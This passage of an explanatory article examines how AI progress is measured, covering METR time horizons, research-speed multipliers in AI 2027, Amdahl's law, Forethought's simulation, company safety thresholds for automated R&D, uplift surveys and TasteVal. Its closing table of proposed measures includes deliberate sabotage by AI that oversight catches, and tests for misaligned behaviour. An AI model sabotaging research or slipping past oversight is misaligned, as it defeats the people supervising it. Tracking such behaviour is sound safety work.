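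The same proportional increase in task length also adds different amounts of difficulty for AI at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis's objection to capability scores applies to time horizons too, even though hours are a familiar unit.

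Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of task and with how the AI is allowed to work. METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimated a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range was 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra came close to saturating the tests.

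### What happens at human parity

METR's scale has no maximum, but it gives strange results as AI becomes as reliable as people. Suppose five systems all complete 90% of one-hour tasks, but their success rates fall at different speeds as tasks get longer.

| System | $\beta$ | Success on 8-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 53% | 9 hours |
| Q | 0.5 | 76% | 81 hours, or two working weeks |
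| R | 0.25 | 84% | 6,561 hours, or three working years |
| S | 0.1 | 88% | 3.5 billion hours |
| T | 0 | 90% | infinite |

System S is only 4 percentage points better than R at 8-hour tasks, but its horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, is about 500,000 times as long. System T succeeds equally often at tasks of every length, so its success rate never falls to 50% and it has no finite horizon.

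Suppose that skilled people, given enough time, can complete 90% of tasks of any length. Human parity would then correspond to an infinite time horizon, and the horizon would have to grow faster and faster as AI approached parity. Unlike a capped score, which makes continuing progress look as if it has stopped, the time horizon could make an ordinary improvement in reliability look like explosive progress. Above parity, it could no longer measure progress, because a system that completed 99% of tasks at every length would have the same infinite horizon as one that merely matched people, even if it worked a thousand times as fast.

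Whether an AI goes off the scale when it matches people depends on how reliable people are. In the original study, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at the others, although they often failed for reasons unrelated to their ability. If skilled people fail at most projects that take ten years, an AI equally likely to fail would have a finite horizon. But any system that succeeded at least slightly more than half the time on tasks of every length would go off the scale.

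There may also be few very long tasks to test. If Richard Ngo is right that people can nearly always split projects longer than a year into smaller parts, those projects are long mainly because they contain a lot of work, and they don't count as long tasks in METR's sense. Testing long tasks would also take a lot of expert time. Timing three experts on each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 10,000 hours, four times as much as all the human attempts in the original study. Cotra wonders whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down once tasks take several weeks.

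Finally, a task that no person can finish has no human completion time. Kwa and colleagues avoided this problem by using only tasks that somebody had completed. ErnestScribbler notes that METR has since used estimated times for some tasks that every human participant failed. This is reasonable for a task that a better-qualified person could probably have finished in 30 hours. It makes much less sense for proving the Riemann hypothesis, because an estimate of 200 or 2,000 years would be a guess about hypothetical people.

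One solution is to estimate a task's difficulty by looking at which AI systems succeed at it, as the ECI does with benchmarks. A problem that only the strongest systems can solve would then have a place on the scale even if no human could solve it. But the scale would no longer be in human hours, and it would still require problems that the best system sometimes gets wrong.

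## How research-speed multipliers are defined and where they break down

Human working hours are a poor unit for a problem that no person can solve, but they may still suit a whole field of research. Forecasters can ask how much sooner a field would make its next advances with AI than without it. The research-speed multiplier is the time that humans alone would need for a given advance, divided by the time it takes with AI:

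$$M = \frac{T_{\text{humans alone}}}{T_{\text{with AI}}}$$

If AI lets a field do 100 years of research in one year, $M$ is 100. A multiplier of 1 means AI makes no difference, and the formula sets no upper limit on $M$.

### The time humans would have needed

We can measure how long an advance took with AI, but we can only estimate how long humans alone would have needed, because we cannot observe the same researchers doing the same work without AI.

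Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, ask how many weeks of work without any post-2024 AI would produce as much progress as one week with it. They count only algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capable AI. In the scenario without AI, researchers may still experiment on AI systems and use them to generate training data, but the systems can't help to choose, design or run the experiments. Computing power may not grow much in either scenario. The human workforce grows as it would have if AI had automated nothing.

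Without the last condition, the comparison could use the company's actual workforce. A company could then raise its multiplier by dismissing half its researchers, because the rest would be slower on their own.

Any error in estimating how long an advance would have taken without AI causes a proportional error in the multiplier. If an advance took one year with AI and would have taken people between 5 and 20 years, the multiplier is between 5 and 20. The estimate also gets harder with time, because researchers in 2026 can still remember working without AI, but their successors may never have worked without it.

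The multiplier breaks down for advances that people could never make. Suppose AI makes two discoveries, each in a year. People would have needed 10 years for the first and would never have made the second. The multiplier is 10 for the first but infinite for the second, so it is infinite for the two together. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the problem and don't know how to solve it. Their scenario's multiplier of 1,000,000 by 2035 is more an illustration than a measurement. They suggest reading it as a loose blend of fields where AI is 1,000 times as fast, fields where it is much faster still, and fields where the multiplier is infinite.

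### Coding, algorithms and overall progress

A company that reports doubling its speed could mean that its programmers write code twice as fast, that it finds better algorithms twice as fast, or that its AI systems improve twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how these very different speedups are related.

AI systems improve because companies train them with more computing power and find better algorithms. Suppose each source provides half the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total rate of progress from 1 to 2, the algorithmic half has to grow from 0.5 to 1.5, so algorithmic research must go three times as fast. If algorithms provided two-thirds of the progress, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's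 share in it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and their experiments matter about equally, which makes the speed of algorithmic research proportional to the square root of the labour. Doubling or tripling that speed therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The labour needed then rises further, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

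| What speeds up | Factor needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Overall AI progress | 2 |
| Algorithmic research | 2 to 3 |
| Researchers' labour | 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 after several months |

A labour factor of 10 means every researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast. As Cotra points out, this is worth much more than making the team ten times as large, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

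Coding is only part of that labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI able to do a company's research coding about 100 times as fast would make algorithmic research only 5 times as fast, since people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what the results meant. If algorithms provide half of overall progress, overall progress would be 3 times as fast. The same AI's speed-up could therefore be accurately reported as 100, 5 or 3, depending on whether the figure refers to coding, algorithmic research or overall progress.

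### The multipliers in AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* is part of the research behind AI 2027, AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company gradually hands its research over to AI. The forecast has four milestones, each an AI system. The first two have to work 30 times as fast as the company's best people and be cheap enough to run in large numbers. The last two have to exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the typical professional.

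| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Months at that multiplier | Median months in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 9.6 | about 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 9.1 | about 4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 4.6 | about 2 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | – |

The fourth column is the human-only time divided by the speed multiplier. Four years of work at 5 times the speed takes 0.8 years, or about 10 months, and 19 years of work at 25 times the speed takes 0.76 years, or about 9 months. The two steps take similar time because the second is nearly five times as much work, but the AI doing it is five times as fast.

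The simulated times are shorter because the multiplier rises along the way. If it grows exponentially from $m_1$ to $m_2$ while researchers get through $H$ human-only years of work, the step takes

$$T = \frac{H}{m_1} \times \frac{1 - m_1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

For the second step, this gives 0.76 × 0.9 / 2.3, or 0.3 years.

The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are guesses. The 19 years, for instance, depend on how fast research gets harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland count effort in years of research at the 2025 rate. They suppose that 10 years of effort are enough to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and 5 more to build one equal to its best. Total effort has then grown by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The gap between the best researcher and the superintelligent one is twice as large, so total effort has to grow by the same factor two more times, to 33.75 years,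 about 19 more than 15. If the first gap had taken 10 years instead of 5, the same method would give 60 years instead of 19. Their 80% range for this step runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and for the last step from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier of 25 in three ways and got 417, 26 and 24. They set aside the 417, which came from multiplying a list of separate benefits, because it felt too high. The other two estimates rely on a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The respondents estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, and their median answer was 6.25 times. The figures of 250 and 2,000 extend the same kind of answer to systems far better than any of the people the respondents had in mind.

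### How the forecasts have changed

Kokotajlo and Lifland made these forecasts in 2025, assuming that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's new AI Futures Model predicted full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because the organization now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

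The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is speeding up the company's overall progress by a factor of 1.7, 5 months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that a probability below 4%.

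The dates in AI 2027 therefore look much more plausible than they did a year ago. This is some evidence for the lower multipliers, but the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 remain untested because no system has come close to the milestones they apply to.

### A percentage above 100%

The AI Futures Model divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste, which means choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the last stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

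The original version dated the first stage by extrapolating METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI doesn't help. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is currently 2 and will be 20 at full automation, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 then takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in spring 2028.

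In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$\text{share} = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}$$

Here $x$ is the AI's capability, $x_0$ is the midpoint of the curve, $k$ is its steepness, and $L$ is the asymptote, the level that the curve approaches but never reaches. A percentage of tasks would normally have an asymptote of 100%, but AI Futures Project set $L$ higher. It considers an asymptote of exactly 100% unrealistic because people would then always do some important coding tasks better than the AI.

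Suppose $L$ is 105% (an invented value). The curve reaches 100% when $k(x - x_0)$ is about 3, and from then on AI can do all the coding. If $L$ were 100%, the share at the same point would be 95%, and it would keep rising towards 100% without ever reaching it.

No more than 100% of tasks can be automated, so the extra 5% only lets the model reach full automation. It doesn't measure ability beyond human level, which has to enter the model through other quantities, such as research taste. Reaching 100% matters because even a tiny remainder of human work can limit the overall speed. If AI did 99% of the coding instantly and people had to do the last 1%, coding could be at most 100 times as fast.

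### Amdahl's law

The general rule behind that example is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If a share $p$ of the original working time becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If $p$ is 90%, making that part 10 times as fast makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast. Making it 100 times as fast makes the whole job 9.2 times as fast, and even an unlimited speed-up makes it only 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

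Critics have used this law against AI 2027. They argue that if researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI can't speed up, such as gathering data from people, the multiplier can't exceed 10, let alone reach 2,000.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas a better researcher can reach the same result with fewer tasks. Suppose an advance takes 12 experiments, and each needs half a month to choose and half a month to run. People would finish in a year. An AI that chose the same experiments instantly would finish in 6 months, which is the twofold speed-up that the law allows. If it chose well enough to need only 3 experiments, it would finish in 6 weeks, an eightfold speed-up.

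This reply works for experiments, but not for steps that cleverness can't remove. One critic imagined research as 200 activities, ten of which AI did no better than people. If those ten made up 1% of the work, the multiplier could never exceed 100. Defenders of the scenario answered that its milestones already account for the weakest skill, because a system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only once it can do the whole job 30 times as fast. If AI couldn't speed up ten of the activities, it wouldn't have reached the milestone.

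That answer is correct, but largely by definition. The remaining disagreement is about how long AI will take to learn the last few skills. AI could be superhuman at 95% of research for years while companies worked on the rest, and Amdahl's law would apply in full throughout. The definition also excludes the time experiments take to run, which is a separate limit.

### Experiments and harder problems

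If every researcher suddenly worked 30 times as fast with the same computers, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut progress per hour of thought to about 22% of its normal level, so research would go about 7 times as fast instead of 30. Their evidence is thin. It includes a poll of six AI safety researchers on how they would cope with a tenth of their computing power, and Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the answer because frontier companies depend more on large experiments.

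Research also tends to get harder as a field advances. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It also found falling returns to research in other fields, including agriculture and medicine.

A constant multiplier doesn't guarantee constant progress. Suppose AI continues to do research 25 times as fast as people. An advance that would take people a year takes the AI about two weeks. If the next advance is so much harder that it would take people 10 years, it takes the AI nearly 5 months. The multiplier is still 25, but the field is moving much more slowly. To predict how much AI will improve in a year, forecasters need to know both the multiplier and how fast the problems get harder.

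### Forethought's simulation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combine these effects in a simulation for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine a company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking, but it gets no new chips, so its computing power for experiments stays the same.

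Davidson and Houlden use a standard economic formula to estimate the immediate effect. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the speed of research by the square root of 30, about 5.5, because the formula gives experiments half the weight. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Together these make research about 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden also consider surveys and other methods, and choose a cautious range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8.

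Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula sets no upper limit on research speed. If thinking speed rose a million times while the chips stayed the same, research would go 1,000 times as fast. Whether that is realistic depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments, which Davidson and Houlden describe as an important assumption.

The simulation then lets the AI systems improve themselves. Better software provides more research labour, which produces better software. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on a number called $r$, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes

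$$2^{\,p(1/r - 1)}$$

times as long as the one before, where $p$ reflects the diminishing returns to extra labour (a different $p$ from the one in Amdahl's law). At the median assumptions, $r$ is 1.2 and $p$ is 0.3, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. If $r$ were 0.8, each would take 5% more. Davidson and Houlden also make $r$ fall as software approaches its limits, so the acceleration eventually ends.

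They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. AI 2027's median forecast is more aggressive than about four-fifths of their simulations.

To keep the model simple, Davidson and Houlden count every improvement in a system's thinking as extra copies of the system. If a smarter system speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as a doubling of software. One objection is that more copies can't always replace better thinking, just as a larger group of people can't always replace a genius.

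The conversion can survive this objection if it proceeds in small steps. Suppose a slightly better researcher is worth three average ones and makes research 1.5 times as fast. Ten such steps would make research 58 times as fast and count as 59,049 copies. The number of copies is just bookkeeping, so the conversion doesn't require that 59,049 average researchers could really do the work. But it does assume that each step is worth as much as the one before. The evidence comes from differences among people, so it can't show what a step is worth beyond the best of them. The simulation underestimates progress if superhuman researchers can see ideas that no person could, and overestimates it if experiments hold them back.

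### Safety thresholds stated as rates

Multipliers also appear in forecasts and company policies that try to identify when AI has begun to accelerate its own development. These forecasts and policies need a measure of progress that covers both computing power and algorithms. One candidate is effective compute, the computing power researchers would have needed to match a new model's performance using the old algorithms. If a model uses twice as much computing power as its predecessor and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

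In a 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked about the probability of a threefold acceleration, defined as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among eight AI forecasting experts and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at general forecasting. When METR asked both groups to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The two groups therefore disagreed less about what such AI would do than their first answers suggested.

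Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research that the company's models can meet in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that overall AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

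Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate, not 18-fold. An earlier version of the policy was ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. On Cotra's figures, doubling productivity would be much easier to reach.

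The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its highest threshold for AI self-improvement at a fivefold speed-up, meaning that the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A superhuman research agent would also meet the threshold.

The next table compares the three, supposing that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year.

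| Threshold | What has to speed up | Compared with | Factor | Growth in a year at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | overall AI capabilities | fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 2 | 100-fold |
| METR's pilot | effective compute | 2018 to 2024 | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | development of a new model generation | 2024 | 5 | 100,000-fold |

An advantage of these thresholds is that AI can reach them before it can do everything a researcher does. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's case that its risks were low, partly because Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility of research accelerating a great deal before it is fully automated.

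A disadvantage is that a company can be on either side of the threshold depending on the baseline. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR saw the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate of about 2 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says more cautiously that the mid-July models had plausibly done so.

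Anthropic's policy suggests that lower thresholds might be useful as earlier warnings. It sets no higher threshold, so multiplying the rate of progress by 20 would meet the same definition as doubling it.

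## What measured speed-ups and output rates show

A rule about doubling the pace of research is only as reliable as the measurement of that pace. Researchers can survey staff about how much AI helps them, run controlled trials, examine company records, or infer the effect from revenue. The results range from programmers working more slowly with AI to an eightfold increase in code, mostly because the methods measure different things at different times.

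### Timing programmers and asking them

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. It was measured with models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the participants knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. The more lasting lesson is that people can be wrong about whether AI helped at all, even on work they have just finished.

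By February 2026, METR had newer data from a follow-up, for which Lifland and colleagues cite speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. They add that METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. This problem gets worse as AI improves. If half of all programmers work 1.1 times as fast with AI and the other half work 3 times as fast, but the second half refuse to give up AI for a trial, the trial will measure a speed-up of 1.1.

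Surveys avoid this difficulty because nobody has to work without AI. In April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of 4 on average, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. But in May, METR reviewed the company's February risk report and judged the staff survey in that report to be weak evidence. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions, and its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

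For their August forecast, Lifland and colleagues relied more on the growth in these answers than on their level. If staff always exaggerate by a similar amount, the trend could still be about right. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the April figure reflected Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo estimated 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. He estimated the current uplift at 2, between the trial's 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, and the staff's 4.

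Subtracting 1 makes the doubling time very sensitive to the early answers. If staff had started at 1.05 instead of 1.25, uplift minus 1 would have doubled every 1.2 months, and if they had started at 1.5, every 2.7 months. METR's programmers misjudged their own speed by nearly 40 percentage points, so people probably can't distinguish these starting points by introspection.

### Where the figure of 1.7 comes from

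Company records don't depend on anybody's impressions. Anthropic has reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding is half of research and nothing else got faster, each researcher would be about 2.8 times as productive under the square-root rule that Cotra uses for labour and experiments. But AI tends to write longer code. In METR's first trial, programmers who had completed tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. If Anthropic's new code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the productivity estimate falls to 2.1. It falls further if staff now write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

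METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central calculation, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounds this to about 2 and wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

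Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

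The 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress that Lifland and colleagues derived from these findings is 1 plus 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6. If AI caused only half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the central figure would be about 1.5.

Although 1.7 is lower than Kokotajlo's 2 from August, it describes a much larger effect, because the 2 was for coding alone. Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of self-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028.

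That spread is more informative than the agreement in August, when Kokotajlo estimated the date of full coding automation from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. He was struck that all three methods gave almost the same answer, and took this as some reason for confidence. Three months later the group revised its forecasts heavily, which suggests that agreement between methods is weak evidence when one person has guessed the inputs to all of them.

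### Revenue

Customers presumably pay more for AI when it does more for them. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give this method less weight than coding uplift, partly because it is less clear how much revenue would correspond to full coding automation. Revenue can also grow for reasons other than better AI, such as a company devoting more of its chips to customers.

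Growth in the industry's total revenue can also be misleading. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This looks like acceleration, but OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. An invented example shows the effect:

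| Year | Company A, tripling every year | Company B, growing tenfold every year | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | – |
| 2 | $30 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | 3.6-fold |
| 3 | $90 billion | $100 billion | $190 billion | 4.8-fold |
| 4 | $270 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,270 billion | 6.7-fold |

Neither company speeds up, yet the total grows faster every year. As Todd recognises, the industry would really be accelerating if the faster company kept up its pace, but that wouldn't show that AI had started to improve more quickly.

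### TasteVal

Surveys, trials and revenue mix many kinds of help. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to isolate one of them, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them private.

The AI under test doesn't write experiment code. It describes an experiment to a separate coding agent, which is the same in every run, and the agent carries it out and reports back. The AI then plans the next experiment, and so on until it has used 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours by the clock. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same agent and the same limits but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret them. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main result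 is a ratio:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the AI needs to reach the same score}}$$

If an AI takes 20 hours to reach the score an expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

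This ratio means the same thing above 1 as below it. Its weakness is that it compares the AI and the expert at the lower of their final scores, so an AI that passes the expert's final score after 4 hours gets a multiplier of 10 whether it then stops improving or goes on to double that score. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converting the result into human units. If model B is 3 times as efficient as the experts and model C is 4 times as efficient as B, C gets a multiplier of 12. Later models can be added to the chain without any more human attempts, as long as the tasks leave room for better scores.

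Efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores, measured against the experts' without regard to computing time, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Efficiency can grow faster than scores if extra computing time adds little to a score. For example, if doubling the computing time raises a score from 100 to 105, an AI that reaches 105 with no extra time has doubled its efficiency while improving its result by 5%.

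When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as on their small tasks.

The tasks also provide a quick and reliable score for whether an experiment worked, which researchers at a frontier company rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be confident about the drop.

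TasteVal doesn't test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, addressed this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig et al. estimate that other human researchers would agree with them on 77%. This test reintroduces a human ceiling, because a model that preferred a proposal for merits the researchers had missed would lose marks.

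TasteVal also provides little evidence about originality. Among 540 of the models' submissions, Jaffe and Sherburn found none with a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so the result doesn't show that AI can only recombine human ideas. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little for invention, or the tasks don't require it.

### From code to useful software

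An output rate is the amount of finished work per unit of time or money. Measuring it requires deciding what counts as finished, but unlike measuring a speed-up, it doesn't require estimating what people would have done without AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer did double. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence against a large increase in obviously faulty code. But the number of reversals must have roughly doubled, and developers can raise their count of pull requests by splitting one large change into two small ones.

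Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A limit at a single later stage can produce a gap this large. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 130. With AI, the programmers write 280 changes, but the reviewers still check only 130, so releases rise by 30% and the other 150 changes wait for review. Hiring more reviewers would help until the team ran short of something else, such as ideas for new features or people who want them. Amdahl's law applies here to software releases as it does to research.

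*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a review bottleneck in records from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the study could compare changes at early adopters with changes at companies that had not yet adopted them. Coding productivity rose more than output did. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. A November update covers 720,542 engineers, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

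Bottlenecks are only part of the explanation. Some of the extra code probably isn't worth releasing, since people write more of it when it takes so little effort. Counting releases is therefore a better guide than counting changes. Time saved for users would be better still, but it is the hardest to measure and the slowest to appear.

### Counting papers and discoveries

The same thing can happen in science. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions for its two previous editions. By November 2026, its public list for 2027 had 1,665, even though the organisers had limited each author to five. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors must now submit a video of one of them explaining the work.

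Submissions therefore at least doubled, but that doesn't mean theoretical computer science advanced twice as fast. AI solved major problems in 2026, so some of the additional submissions may be excellent, though the total doesn't show how many.

Even if every paper were correct and well understood, some would matter far more than others. Suppose a field produces 1,000 ordinary results in a year, each worth 1 unit, and one great result worth 5,000. If AI doubles the number of ordinary results, the count rises by almost 100%, but the total value rises by only 17%, from 6,000 to 7,000. A second great result would instead raise the total value by 83% while adding only one result to the count.

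There are several ways to assign such weights, and all of them have problems:

- **Prizes and prices** exist for only a few discoveries.
- **Citations** take years to accumulate, and AI can write papers that cite other papers.
- **The time people would have needed** has no finite value for a discovery that people would never have made.
- **Experts' rankings** work only while the experts can follow the results.

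Rankings seem the best of these for now. A panel could compare discoveries in pairs and turn its judgements into a scale, as GDPval's graders do with office work. But a discovery's worth also depends on what people already know. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, and the second proof added much less to the field than the first. If the order had been reversed, the companies would have swapped places in any count that favours being first, even though their systems would have been the same.

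### Fourteen measures of automated research

A single measure can mislead in many ways, so it makes sense to collect several. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen measures that companies could track to see how far AI has taken over AI research, how fast the field is moving, and whether people can still supervise the work.

| Measure | Type of scale |
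|---|---|
| AI's results on research tasks | capped for test scores, open-ended for time horizons |
| AI alone against people alone and mixed teams | depends on the test |
| Deliberate sabotage that oversight catches | capped share |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | depends on the test |
| Computing needed for a fixed level of performance | capped as a percentage saved, open-ended as a factor |
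| Speed-ups that staff report | open-ended |
| AI's role in major decisions | mostly fixed survey answers |
| Researchers' time spent on each activity | capped shares |
| AI-generated work with defects | capped share |
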